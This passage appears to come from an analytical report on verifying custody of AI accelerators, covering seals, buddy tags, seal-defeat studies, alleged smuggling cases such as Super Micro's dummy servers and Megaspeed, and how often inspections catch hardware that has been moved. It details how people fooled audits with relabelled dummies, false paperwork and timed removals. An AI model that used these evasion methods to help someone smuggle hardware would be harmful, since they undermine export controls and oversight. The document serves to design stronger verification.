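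The COBRA seal is difficult to copy because its cable is cut in a random pattern. Anyone can print a second label for server 467, but even the manufacturer would find it very hard to cut a second cable in the same pattern. Other designs use the random features of swirled plastics or patterned composites. These features work as a tag even without a wire, but the verifier needs an image from the first inspection, stored where the operator can't replace it. Like a barcode, such a tag on a server case would identify only the case, not the accelerators inside.

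### Buddy tags

Slides from Princeton University (2020) compare three ways to tag a warhead under an arms-control treaty: a serial number on the weapon, a unique identifier on the weapon, and a buddy tag, which is a separate object. A state may refuse to let inspectors attach anything to a warhead because it worries about safety or what they might learn up close. For this reason, *Minimally Intrusive Verification of Deep Nuclear Warhead Reductions* (DeLand, Glaser and colleagues, 2017) returned to the buddy tag, which researchers at Sandia had first proposed around 1990.

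The state receives one buddy tag for each warhead it has declared and keeps it near that warhead. Inspectors arrive at short notice, and the state must produce one tag for every warhead at the site. The tag has a tamper-indicating case and a motion sensor. Without the sensor, a state with more warheads than tags could rush tags from other sites to the one the inspectors had picked without being detected. Reimold, Hepler and Schaffner describe a prototype in *Development and Demonstration of a Buddy-Tag Prototype*.

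In the earlier example, an operator received 1,040 servers but declared 1,000, so it would have only 1,000 tags. If all the servers were in the hall, an inspector who counted them would find 40 without tags. If the 40 extra servers were in a warehouse, the inspector would have to find the warehouse first, but could then recognise the violation immediately because the servers had no tags.

Buddy tags would suit an agreement that limits the number of accelerators, but they are a poor defence against diversion. An operator that has secretly sold a server has a strong incentive to put a dummy next to the tag left behind, whereas a state that hides extra warheads gains nothing by displaying a fake one.

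### How long it takes to defeat a seal

Defeating a seal means gaining access without leaving evidence that the inspector will notice, so cutting the wire does not count. Roger Johnston's Vulnerability Assessment Team, first at Los Alamos National Laboratory and later at Argonne, spent many years measuring how hard this is. *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices* (Johnston and Garcia) covers 94 seals, with a focus on protecting computers and storage media. *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* (Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco, 2002) covers another 198.

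Argonne National Laboratory's *Defeating Existing Tamper-Indicating Seals* covers 244 seals studied in detail, ranging from simple mechanical seals to high-tech electronic ones. The most expensive cost 10,000 times as much as the cheapest. More than half were in use for critical applications, and about 19 per cent, or some 46 designs, played a role in nuclear safeguards.

The team measured how quickly one person, working alone and well practised in the attack, could defeat each of these 244 seal designs using only low-tech methods. In an earlier press release, Los Alamos National Laboratory reported times between three seconds and two hours, with an average of four minutes. The technician in the earlier example had the door of rack 117 open for more than 15 minutes, long enough for three attacks of average length.

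These results are roughly two decades old, and the attack times exclude the hours of practice beforehand. The average also covers very different products. A two-hour attack is hard to carry out in an aisle with a working camera, while a three-second attack may be finished before a guard notices. Still, the results make it hard to treat an intact seal alone as proof that nobody has tampered with the equipment.

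Johnston's team has argued that the way people use and inspect seals matters as much as the design. An expensive seal adds little if the inspector only checks that it is closed and never compares it with the record. In *Nuclear Safeguards and Security*, Johnston, Warner and colleagues also recommend having people try to defeat a system to find its weaknesses, paying more attention to insiders, and not confusing inventory with security. The last point applies to asset tags because an inventory system is good at finding honest mistakes, such as a server in the wrong rack, but its designers usually don't assume that someone wants the count to be wrong.

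Safeguards specialists reasonably reply that they never meant a seal to provide all the evidence. ESARDA describes seals and cameras as auxiliary. Someone who defeated the seal on container 83 would still have to avoid the camera and hope that the inspector did not remeasure the contents. But this reply holds only if inspectors remeasure some containers whose seals are intact. If they always accept an intact seal, it becomes the main evidence, even if the official procedure calls it auxiliary.

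The same applies to servers. Suppose an operator has replaced 40 of the 1,000 servers in the example hall with dummies and defeated all 40 seals. An inspector who trusts the seals will find none of the dummies. If the inspector opens 20 sealed servers at random, the chance of finding at least one is about 56 per cent, rising to about 96 per cent over four such visits.

Manufacturers and agencies have continued to test newer designs, including a sealing bolt that combines an ultrasonic identity element with an optical-fibre cable. Its developers report that it went through field trials and a favourable vulnerability assessment before inspectors put the first bolts on dry storage containers. Agencies have good reason to keep the details of such tests secret, but the secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to compare the results with Johnston's attack times.

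### What changes when the container is a server

People rarely need to open a container of stored nuclear material, but technicians have to open servers to repair them. If 2 to 5 per cent of the servers in the example hall need a repair under the lid each month, technicians will break 20 to 50 lid seals a month. In 2023 the IAEA verified 26,000 seals across 1,367 facilities and other locations, an average of 19 each. The example hall would break more seals in a month than the agency verified at an average location in a year. Sealing the rack doors instead would take only 500 seals, but staff in the example open racks 500 times a month.

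One million accelerators would fill 125,000 servers, so sealing each lid once would take about five times as many seals as the IAEA verified in 2025. Any AI treaty that borrowed its methods from nuclear safeguards would have to allow for the larger number of seals.

An electronic seal that technicians may open and close themselves would probably be the most practical choice. The verifier would receive a dated list of openings to compare with the work orders. They would then recheck the 20 to 50 opened servers and a random sample of the rest, instead of all 1,000. The seal can't show what the technician did with the lid off, so the verifier would still have to authenticate the accelerators afterwards.

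Rechecking a server is much easier than rechecking some nuclear material. Once an operator has buried spent fuel and closed the repository, nobody can realistically measure the fuel again, so inspectors depend on unbroken records. A server remains accessible, and its accelerators have serial numbers and, in recent models, cryptographic keys. If a seal is broken, a verifier who trusts those keys can recheck the accelerators in minutes.

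Replica servers can be harder to detect than replica uranium containers. A dummy uranium container has to pass a radiation measurement, but if the inspector never opens a server or connects a cable to it, a dummy only has to look right.

Hidden stocks are also harder to find. After Iraq's secret weapons programme was discovered in 1991, the IAEA concluded that its checks had worked well on declared material but that it was poorly equipped to find undeclared material. It now takes dust samples, which can reveal traces of nuclear work, and has wider rights of access in states that have accepted an additional agreement. Accelerators leave no comparable trace in dust, so a verifier looking for undeclared ones would have to rely on other evidence, such as shipping records, power use or information from people who know where they are.

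The IAEA's laser curtain, a newer safeguards tool, might suit spare servers, which can disappear without interrupting any jobs. The curtain detects anyone who enters a defined storage area, so the containers inside don't need individual seals. By the end of 2024, five facilities in four states had one. Staff would trigger it constantly in a working data hall, but they enter a locked storeroom of switched-off servers far less often, and the verifier could check the stock after each visit.

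## The Super Micro case: serial numbers moved to dummy servers

US prosecutors allege that three men linked to the server manufacturer Super Micro Computer (Supermicro) staged thousands of dummy servers in Southeast Asia after the real ones had gone to China. The manufacturer and the US government both tried to check on the servers, and both times the men allegedly put replicas with plausible labels in a warehouse.

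The indictment in *United States v. Liaw, Chang and Sun* became public on 19 March 2026. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded Super Micro, sat on its board and was its senior vice president of business development. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a manager in its Taiwan office. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". Prosecutors did not charge the company. Sun has since pleaded guilty, but his plea does not prove the case against the other two, so the account below remains an allegation.

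### The route through Taiwan and Company-1

The U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, in *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, describes the route in roughly these steps:

1. Liaw and Chang told executives of a Southeast Asian company, which prosecutors call Company-1, to order servers as if for its own use.
2. Super Micro shipped the servers, many of which it had assembled in the United States, to its facilities in Taiwan.
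3. Company-1 took delivery elsewhere in Southeast Asia.
4. A logistics company repacked the servers in unmarked boxes before they went on to China.

The defendants and Company-1's executives allegedly also wrote false records naming Company-1 as the end user, so that Super Micro's own staff would approve the orders. The servers contained Nvidia's H100, H200 and B200 accelerators, and nobody involved had a licence to send them to China.

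Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. In their press release, prosecutors quantified the diversion only for late April to mid-May 2025, when at least $510 million worth of servers allegedly went to China. News reports often treat the whole $2.5 billion as diverted, as Scannell (2026) does in *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion*.

Prosecutors do not give an exact number of servers. If a server with eight accelerators cost between $300,000 and $500,000, $510 million would have bought roughly 1,000 to 1,700 of them. That would be at least as many as the example hall holds, diverted in about three weeks. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* quotes an FBI official who mentions only "hundreds of servers", which would mean an average price above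 $510,000. The Manhattan prosecutors' version of the release quotes the same official as saying "significant quantities" instead. The alleged use of thousands of dummies fits the estimate of 1,000 to 1,700 servers better than "hundreds".

### Where the prosecution stands

Sun pleaded guilty in Manhattan on 8 October 2026 as part of a deal with prosecutors (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). He admitted four counts, which cover export controls, smuggling, defrauding the United States and obstructing justice (The Indian Express, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). His sentencing is set for 8 September 2027, and the parties have not disclosed whether he will cooperate (Tom's Hardware, *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*).

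Liaw has pleaded not guilty. His trial was due to start in November 2026, but Patel (2026), in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, reports that it was postponed to March 2027 after Liaw's lawyer disclosed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena. Chang had not appeared in court when Sun pleaded guilty. Sun allegedly prepared the dummy servers, and if he testifies, he may describe them to a jury.

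### The manufacturer's audit of August 2025

As Company-1's purchases grew, Super Micro's compliance team put shipments on hold and started audits, according to a summary of the indictment, *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Chang also allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor, worked with Company-1's executives to manage access during audits, and helped produce false leases to suggest that Company-1 had enough data-centre space for its servers.

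For an audit in August 2025, the defendants allegedly staged dummy servers at a warehouse that Company-1 rented. Prosecutors have published photographs of some of them. Scannell writes that Sun sent photographs and videos of staged servers to an auditor who was "off-site enjoying entertainment paid for" by Company-1. She does not date this, so it may have happened during a different audit. It is also unclear whether this auditor was the "friendly" one.

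An audit of this kind is supposed to check that the servers are present and that none are missing. The defendants probably expected someone to count them, since otherwise a handful of replicas would have been enough. An auditor who relies on photos learns even less than one who scans labels in person, because a photo of a box does not establish where the box is or when the photo was taken. The auditor could have made the deception harder by choosing a serial number during a live video call and asking to see that server opened, though a friendly auditor presumably would not have asked.

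None of this tested whether custody had been continuous. The servers that allegedly left in April and May had been gone for about three months by August, so even a perfect audit would have revealed the loss long after the hardware had reached China.

The identity of the alleged conspirators is a harder problem than the dummy servers. In August, Super Micro was the verifier and Company-1 was the operator that had to prove it still held the servers, but two of the defendants worked for Super Micro. Evidence collected by the verifier loses its usual advantage if the verifier's managers choose the auditor and decide what the auditor sees. A larger sample or better labels would have made little difference because the auditor was not at the site.

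Super Micro also had money at stake in the checks it carried out. According to The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026), the buyer accounted for about 5% of what Super Micro earned in 2024 and 2025. A sales department has an obvious interest in keeping such a customer. Compliance staff need the authority to hold a shipment even when a senior vice president wants it released, and an outside auditor would ideally report to somebody with no sales targets.

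In *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026), Super Micro said the alleged conduct, including "efforts to circumvent" export law, violated its policies and compliance controls. This is slightly different from admitting that anyone had got around the controls, and the company also described its compliance programme as robust. Constantin reports that in August it said its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme.

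The alleged facts fit parts of that defence, because a compliance team that stops shipments and orders audits has at least reacted to a suspicious customer. But if executives could then lift the holds and influence the audits, the controls gave little protection against those executives.

### The Commerce Department's check of December 2025

In December 2025 the Commerce Department carried out a post-shipment verification, a visit to check that exported goods are where the exporter said they would be. The alleged preparations took place at a warehouse that Company-1 rented and involved some of the same dummies as in August. Sun and another broker allegedly did the following:

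1. They took the dummies out of their boxes.
2. They used a hair dryer to remove labels and serial number stickers and to put labels and stickers on the dummies and the boxes.
3. They packed the dummies in Super Micro's boxes again.

Heat softens the glue on many stickers, making them easier to peel off in one piece. The two men may have needed new serial numbers because the dummies had stood in for other servers in August, though prosecutors have not given a reason in their press releases. According to The Indian Express, Sun allegedly also made false statements to a Commerce Department officer during the inspection about the servers supposedly in storage.

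Which label would have prevented the swap depends on whether the stickers on the dummy servers were copies or originals peeled off real servers. Patel writes of identities swapped between real hardware and decoys, but the U.S. Attorney's Office describes only the removal and attachment of labels, without saying that the stickers on the dummies came from real servers. A label that is hard to copy would have helped against printed copies, but an original could still have been moved with its number intact unless it was also designed to break when removed.

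A serial number check is stricter than a count because an inspector with the exporter's list can notice a duplicate, a missing number or a number that belongs to another customer. But the inspector will find these only if the people who prepare the warehouse make a mistake. If they have the same list and enough stickers, they can make every number match, because the inspector compares the list only with the labels.

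Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and the other broker at work, and the Justice Department has published stills. Prosecutors have not said in either press release who owned the cameras or how investigators obtained the footage. If the landlord or Company-1 owned them, investigators obtained useful evidence from a system that the verifier did not control. If investigators installed them, they must have suspected Company-1 before the inspection. Prosecutors filed the indictment on 17 March 2026, about three months after the inspection, which is quick for a case of this size and perhaps suggests that investigators already suspected the company.

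Prosecutors also do not say in these releases what the inspectors concluded. They describe the staging as "an attempt to pass" the inspection, and the attempt may have succeeded or failed. The case is therefore evidence that people thought dummies could pass, but not of how often they do. The same caution applies to the August audit. Investigators may have uncovered the scheme through the checks, the footage, the defendants' alleged encrypted messages, or something else.

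### What other checks could have found

Prosecutors describe the dummies as "non-working, physical replicas". Their releases do not describe the insides, so it is unclear exactly what an inspector would have found by opening one. The description is still enough to compare the main alternatives to reading the label.

| Check | What it could have added | How the same people might have staged it |
|---|---|---|
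| Tag bonded to the case | Damage when somebody moves the tag | Obtain spare tags, or move the whole panel to which the tag is attached |
| Door log for the warehouse | Times when real servers left and dummies arrived | Write false entries, or never bring the real servers to that warehouse |
| Opening the case | Missing or fake accelerators | Put a few real servers within easy reach and steer the inspector towards them |
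| Powering on the server | Failure of a non-working replica to start | Put a cheap computer in the case to run the lights and display a serial number |
| Querying the chip | A signed reply that a replica cannot produce by itself | Relay the question to the real chip in China |

A bonded tag would have prevented a transfer by hair dryer if heat also destroyed the tag. But the servers passed through Super Micro's facilities in Taiwan, where Chang worked for the company. If a corrupt manager could order spare tags, somebody could have bonded a valid one to each dummy from the start. To detect that, the verifier would have needed a tag with features that nobody can reproduce, and a photograph of it, taken before delivery and stored in a database that the sales staff could not access.

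A door log would have been much weaker evidence. Company-1 rented the warehouse, so it could probably have controlled the log or explained away awkward entries. The log would also have covered the servers only once they reached the warehouse. If the logistics company collected them somewhere else, even an accurate log would show only that they hadn't arrived. To get useful evidence of continuous custody, Super Micro would have had to seal the shipments in Taiwan and send somebody it trusted to open them at the destination.

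Opening a case would have been the easiest serious check. If every server on display was a dummy, opening one would probably have been enough. The inspector would have needed to choose it freely, because Chang allegedly helped to manage access during the company's audits. The alleged conspirators could have prepared by keeping a few genuine servers, or by putting fake boards under large heat sinks, the metal blocks that cool the accelerators and hide them from view. But filling thousands of replicas with convincing parts would have been much more work than putting stickers on them.

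Powering on a server would have exposed a replica that really did not work. Doing this is less convenient in a warehouse than in a data hall, because the building may lack a suitable power supply and the inspector may have to move the server to one. A lit display would be little evidence that the server is genuine, so the inspector would have to run a task that needs the accelerators, or obtain an attestation over a cable with no outside network connection.

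Querying the chip in this way would have properly tested whether it was genuine, provided that its secret key had not been compromised. Of the checks in the table, this one would have been the hardest for the people in this case to fake for thousands of servers. But it would not have ensured that the servers stayed in place, since someone could have dismantled genuine machines after the inspectors left.

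All five checks also depend on the honesty of the person carrying them out. An auditor who accepts entertainment instead of doing an inspection can accept a fabricated attestation report as easily as a photograph. Even if the Commerce Department's officers checked only labels, their visit was valuable because neither Super Micro nor Company-1 employed them.

### Servers without a data centre to put them in

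Chang allegedly helped to produce false leases, presumably because Company-1 did not have enough real data-centre space for its orders. This warning sign could have been spotted without inspecting any servers.

Running servers, rather than just storing them in a warehouse, takes a great deal of power. At the assumed prices, $2.5 billion would have bought 5,000 to 8,300 servers. The newest servers in the example hall draw about 14 kilowatts each, so that many would need 70 to 117 megawatts before cooling. Older H100 servers use somewhat less. Company-1 would have needed five to eight buildings the size of the example hall, or a few much larger ones.

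A shortage of space does not prove diversion. A buyer may order early because servers are scarce, or its building may be behind schedule. But accelerators lose value as newer ones appear, and few companies would leave billions of dollars' worth of them in boxes for long. A buyer who keeps ordering while earlier deliveries remain in storage should have a convincing explanation.

Leases are easier to verify than stickers because third parties can confirm the details. The landlord knows who rents the building, and the local power company knows how much electricity it can supply there. Super Micro could have asked both before the servers left Taiwan, using contact details that did not come from Company-1 or Chang.

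US officials have reportedly pointed to gaps in Nvidia's due diligence on smuggling, according to *NVIDIA's Smuggling Problem Is Getting Worse* (Dent, 2026). Patel summarizes Nvidia's position, which it has stated repeatedly, as that it complies with export rules and cannot see what happens to hardware after it leaves authorised channels. That reasonably explains why Nvidia did not notice dummy servers in a warehouse, especially since Super Micro sold the real ones, but it is a weaker answer on data-centre capacity, which a supplier can ask about before shipping the accelerators.

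## Servers moved in transit or after an inspection

A smuggler needs dummy servers only if someone will inspect the place where the real ones should be. Diverting the servers before they arrive, or moving them after inspectors have seen them, is simpler.

### Trackers hidden in shipments

In August 2025 Reuters reported that US authorities had secretly put location trackers in some shipments of advanced chips. Its two sources with direct knowledge said the authorities tracked only selected shipments under investigation, according to The Nation's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* (2025). Fortune (2025) reports that the trackers were meant to help build cases against smugglers. Investigators have used trackers for decades to follow other controlled goods, such as aircraft parts.

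Five other people, who worked in the AI server supply chain, told Reuters they knew of trackers in shipments from manufacturers such as Dell and Super Micro. According to BusinessDay, they said the trackers were usually in the packaging, but did not know who put them there or at what point on the route. Reuters could not find out how often the authorities had used them. Crouse (2025), in *US Reportedly Hid Trackers in Shipments to Monitor AI Chips*, adds that some were inside the servers. The Decoder's *U.S. authorities have reportedly embedded secret GPS trackers in shipments* notes that the government had not officially confirmed the practice. All these articles rely on the same Reuters report, so they do not corroborate one another.

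A tracker reports only its own position, so to prove that a particular server moved, investigators need separate evidence linking the tracker to that server, such as a photograph of the tracker next to the serial number at installation. Ideally, they also find the same tracker in the same server when they seize it. In the Super Micro case, a logistics company allegedly repacked the servers in unmarked boxes, so a tracker in the original packaging would not have followed them to China. One inside a server would have, but the steel case weakens its signal, and anyone who opens the case may find it.

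If a tracker turns up in Shenzhen, its link to the server matters less, because neither an honest recipient nor a smuggler has a reason to send the tracker there on its own. If it keeps reporting from Kuala Lumpur, a smuggler may have found it and left it behind. Trackers are therefore much better at exposing a diverted shipment than at showing that a shipment arrived safely.

### False labels and false paperwork

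The relabelled processors in the Justice Department's Operation Gatekeeper came from American warehouses. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Alan Hao Hsu and his Houston company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. Over about seven months, Hsu and others exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million of H100 and H200 processors, using false paperwork about the goods and their recipients.

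A related complaint against Fanyue Gong, who owned a technology company in New York, alleges that his workers replaced Nvidia's labels with ones reading "SANDKYAN", the name of a company that did not exist. Straw purchasers had allegedly claimed that the processors were for customers in the United States or in countries that needed no licence, and the export papers allegedly described them as generic computer parts.

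The stickers in this case allegedly made genuine Nvidia products look like something else, whereas those in the Super Micro case allegedly made replicas look like genuine servers. A customs officer could not have identified the products from the label alone, but a new sticker does not change the serial number that the processor reports electronically.

Benlin Yuan, the head of a Virginia IT company, allegedly helped recruit people to inspect the relabelled goods for a Hong Kong logistics company and agreed to tell them not to mention China. The buyers presumably wanted to be sure that the boxes contained what they had paid for, but with the original labels removed, they, like any other verifier, could not rely on the labels to check.

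The Justice Department does not explain in its release what first exposed the network. Federal authorities had detained some goods, and Yuan allegedly discussed what story might get them released. Hsu and Hao Global had received more than $50 million in transfers from China. By December 2025 the authorities had seized over $50 million in Nvidia hardware and cash, less than a third of the value of the shipments in Hsu's case. The charges against Gong and Yuan were still allegations at that point.

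The case against Greg Lui, who owns Earthmade Computer near Los Angeles, shows how little a truthful shipping record can reveal. The U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) announced his arrest on 1 October 2026. Lui and others allegedly gave manufacturers false documents naming customers in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, then used freight forwarders to send the servers on to China. He is presumed innocent.

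One order from January 2024 was for 27 servers with H100 processors. Hindustan Times' *Greg Lui DOJ charges* gives the price as about $7.614 million, or $282,000 per server. At that price, $300 million would buy about 1,060 servers, slightly more than the example hall holds. A packing list recorded the servers' journey from the Los Angeles area to Kuala Lumpur, and nothing suggests that this part of the route was false. A check at Kuala Lumpur airport could have found every server.

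The evidence against Lui in this order comes from an email in which an alleged co-conspirator told a Malaysian government official that all 27 servers had gone to China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man’s smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026). Prosecutors also cite bank records, including some that show Earthmade received more than $176 million in 2024 from two Malaysia-based shipment companies. Gathering this evidence doesn't require finding a server, but it is slow, as the arrest came about 33 months after the order.

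Malaysian customs officers, by contrast, found two shipments of servers before they left for another Asian country. On 5 June 2026, officers inspected a warehouse in the free trade zone at Kuala Lumpur's main airport, where goods are often only in transit, and found 72 servers with advanced AI chips. The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* reports that the declaration falsely described the servers as "computer components". On 15 October, officers found another 30 servers, declared as electronic components, according to The Straits Times' *AI chips worth $15.5 million seized at Malaysia airport, customs authority says*.

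Re-exporting the servers required a permit. According to Malay Mail's *Customs bust RM52.9m AI server syndicate at KLIA Free Trade Zone* (2026), exporters must also give 30 days' notice if they know or have good reason to suspect that the chips may be for restricted activities. Describing the servers as components avoids both requirements unless someone opens the crate. In these reports, customs officials do not explain whether they acted on a tip or chose the warehouses themselves, so the seizures are weak evidence of how many similar shipments got through.

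The June servers were worth about 735,000 ringgit each and the October servers 1.65 million each, which may mean that the second shipment contained newer hardware. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips* notes that officials had not disclosed the chip type, the destination or the recipient. Officials suspect that one network was behind both attempts and link it to at least five cases worth more than 100 million ringgit in total. The June and October seizures alone add up to 102.4 million, so either the other cases were small or the total is rough.

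In May 2025 a Shanghai company received an $11 million air shipment from Malaysia that the customs document described as "storage chassis" (cases for data-storage equipment). But Bloomberg found that the records, described in The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*, gave a product code for computing servers and a unit price of $264,108, which is far too high for a storage chassis and close to the price of Lui's H100 servers. A simple program could flag such a mismatch before takeoff, though it would miss a smuggler who also falsified the code and the price.

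### Installed, inspected and dismantled

In December 2025 The Information reported that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, was developing its next model on several thousand Nvidia Blackwell chips, which the United States had banned from export to China. Six unnamed people with knowledge of the matter said smugglers had sent the chips to data centres in countries allowed to buy them, then dismantled the servers and brought them to China in pieces.

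Bloomberg Law's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) summarizes The Information's report as saying that the hardware left after passing an inspection by companies that develop server equipment. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia decries 'far-fetched' reports of smuggling in face of DeepSeek training reports* adds that shell companies reportedly bought enough servers for a whole data centre in Southeast Asia and installed them to specification. The server makers that work with Nvidia sent contractors, who confirmed that the installation worked and complied with export rules. Smugglers then took the data centre apart rack by rack.

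The smugglers reportedly preferred servers with eight accelerators to the GB200 NVL72, a full rack of 72, because the smaller machines were easier to move. Tom's Hardware mentions suitcases, which is plausible only for parts, since a complete eight-accelerator server usually weighs more than 100 kilograms. If "several thousand" means 4,000 chips, the smugglers would have had to dismantle 500 servers to carry them this way, half of the servers in the example hall.

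Nvidia called such smuggling "far-fetched". It said it had seen no substantiation and received no tips about "phantom datacenters" built to deceive the company and its partners, and that it pursued every tip. Nvidia was denying that it had evidence, which is weaker than denying that anything happened. The report had six sources, more than many such reports have, but outsiders cannot assess how much each source saw or whether they all relied on the same account.

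Bloomberg found firmer evidence in November 2026 that Blackwell hardware had reached China. A Shanghai company had offered a GB300 NVL72 rack as collateral for a loan and given the rack's serial number in the filing. Bloomberg entered the number in a public warranty database, which listed a 72-accelerator rack made by Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had once claimed that these systems, which can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms, were too big to smuggle.

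Three days later Gigabyte said it had traced the reported serial numbers to shipments it made to a Malaysian customer in late 2025. According to The Straits Times' *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer*, the company did not know how the equipment reached Shanghai. The trace makes smuggling Blackwell systems harder to dismiss as impractical, but it does not confirm The Information's account, because nobody has shown that the rack was ever installed or inspected in Malaysia.

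The serial number worked well here because the borrower wanted to use the rack as security for a loan, which gave it a reason to identify the rack correctly. Another company at the same site listed 32 servers with H200 chips but gave no serial numbers, and Bloomberg found those servers harder to trace. But a serial number in a loan document only identifies a rack that somebody claims to have. Proving that the rack was in the building would require an inspection or an electronic check.

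If The Information's account is correct, the servers were genuine and present during the inspection, and the contractors may have made no mistakes. The list may also have been complete. Dummy servers would have been unnecessary, and a better label or a larger sample would not have revealed a problem. The inspection failed only because it could not show what would happen to the servers afterwards.

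### What the visits to Megaspeed counted

Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company founded in 2023, became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. US officials and Nvidia have visited its sites, and the company and its critics draw very different conclusions from those visits.

An official from the US export-control agency, BIS, visited a Megaspeed data centre in Malaysia in September 2024. *لغز Megaspeed هل وجدت الصين طريقاً سرياً إلى رقائق إنفيديا*, an Arabic summary of a New York Times report, cites three people familiar with the inspections. They said US officials worried that some Nvidia equipment, still in its original boxes, might leave again after the inspection. Officials also suspected that some chips had already gone to China, but had no conclusive evidence.

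The numbers come from a Bloomberg investigation in December 2025. According to a summary on the site of the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, Malaysian and Indonesian customs records showed that Megaspeed had imported 136,000 Nvidia processors, worth at least $4.6 billion, by November 2025. More than half came from the Blackwell line, but Nvidia's teams saw only a few thousand Blackwell processors when they visited the company's data centres. If "more than half" refers to the number of processors, over 60,000 Blackwells would have to be somewhere else, enough to fill the example hall more than seven times.

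Nvidia explains that it also inspected separate warehouses. Crypto News Navigator reports in another summary that an Nvidia official said the hardware there had not gone to China but declined to say whether the amount stored matched the amount missing. Nvidia had said in November that the processors were "where they are supposed to be". Thairath reports that the company said its inspections had accounted for all the chips, and that Bloomberg had found no clear evidence of illegal transfers.

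A published reconciliation would settle much of this by listing the imports by serial number, with the place and date somebody saw each item, or an explanation if nobody did. Without the dates, matching totals could mislead. If an inspector counts 500 boxed servers in one warehouse on Monday and 500 in another on Friday, both counts may cover the same servers if the operator moved the boxes in between and the inspector did not record or mark them. No source alleges that Megaspeed did this, but it is an obvious risk when much of the stock is in boxes.

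A site's power capacity gives a rough check on how many servers it could run. Tom's Hardware's *Bain Capital's data center unit removes disgraced tenant* reports that the operator of a Malaysian site ended Megaspeed's contract and gave 68.4 megawatts of capacity to another customer. At 14 kilowatts per server, that would supply about 4,900 servers, or 39,000 accelerators, not counting power for cooling. Megaspeed also had other sites, so this is consistent with either large stocks in storage or hardware that had gone elsewhere. Ending the contract also makes custody harder to verify, because a tenant that loses its space has a legitimate reason to move every server it keeps there.

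Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and said in December 2025 that BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had all inspected its sites in the previous six months and found no evidence of illicit transfers, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia business partner Megaspeed denies ‘illegal transfer of AI chips’ to China*. But Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* points out that Megaspeed has not disclosed how many processors it owns or what BIS examined. An inspection that found no violation is weak evidence if it covered only a small part of the stock.

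In November 2026 Malaysia's trade ministry was still trying to find out whether any of the imported chips had left the country. It said it had never given Megaspeed's subsidiary an export permit, which companies have needed since July 2025 (Știrile ProTV's *Malaezia anchetează o filială Megaspeed, client Nvidia*). The prime minister said there was no evidence that any had left. On 23 November the US Commerce Department nevertheless put Megaspeed on its Entity List, so exporters need a licence to supply it and will probably not get one (The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026)). The department based the listing on the risk of diversion, not on a finding that diversion took place.

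Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its processors, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections*. If the firm compares its count with the manufacturers' shipping lists, it could establish whether every processor is accounted for. Showing where each one had been since 2023 would be much harder.

### How inspection dates change the odds

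If the operator knows the inspection dates, hardware can be away for almost the whole interval between inspections, like the rack in the earlier example that was gone for twelve weeks between two correct counts. Whether the operator knows the dates also bears on the dispute over "periodic" audits in US law.

Random dates remove this certainty. Suppose inspections come at an average rate of *r* per day, and the date of the last one gives no clue to the next. On any day, the chance that nobody comes is about 1 − *r*. Over *w* days it is about (1 − *r*) multiplied by itself *w* times, which is very close to exp(−*rw*). The chance of at least one inspection while the hardware is away is therefore:

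1 − exp(−*rw*)

If inspections happen once every 30 days on average, *r* is 1/30, and the chance of at least one inspection during a 30-day absence is 63 per cent.

| Average gap between visits | Away for 7 days | Away for 30 days | Away for 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 21% | 63% | 95% |
| 90 days | 7% | 28% | 63% |
| 365 days | 2% | 8% | 22% |

These are only the chances that an inspector arrives during the absence, and the inspector may still miss the loss. In the earlier example, ten of 1,000 servers were missing and the inspector checked 50, with a 40 per cent chance of finding a gap. If each visit uses a fresh random sample, the effective rate falls to 0.4 × *r*. With visits every 30 days on average, the chance of detecting a 30-day absence is 33 per cent instead of 63. For a 90-day absence, it is 70 per cent instead of 95.

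The visits also have to be a surprise. If the operator gets a week's notice and can bring the servers back in five days, choosing the dates at random doesn't help. The operator can get this warning through visas, site access rules and safety training, even if the inspectors never announce the date.

Random visits help most against an operator who plans to bring the hardware back. In the reported Blackwell scheme, the servers left for good. Any later visit that checked them properly would have found them missing, unless dummies had replaced them, so the timing of visits would have affected only how soon the loss was discovered. Fixed visits every 30 days would reveal the loss within 30 days. Random visits at the same average rate would take 30 days on average, with a 5 per cent chance of taking more than 90.

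An inspector could compromise by visiting on one random day in each calendar month. That limits the longest wait between visits to about two months, but after an early visit the operator knows that no other will come that month. Adding a few visits on entirely random dates would remove that certainty, though it would mean more inspections.

### What door and tag records would add

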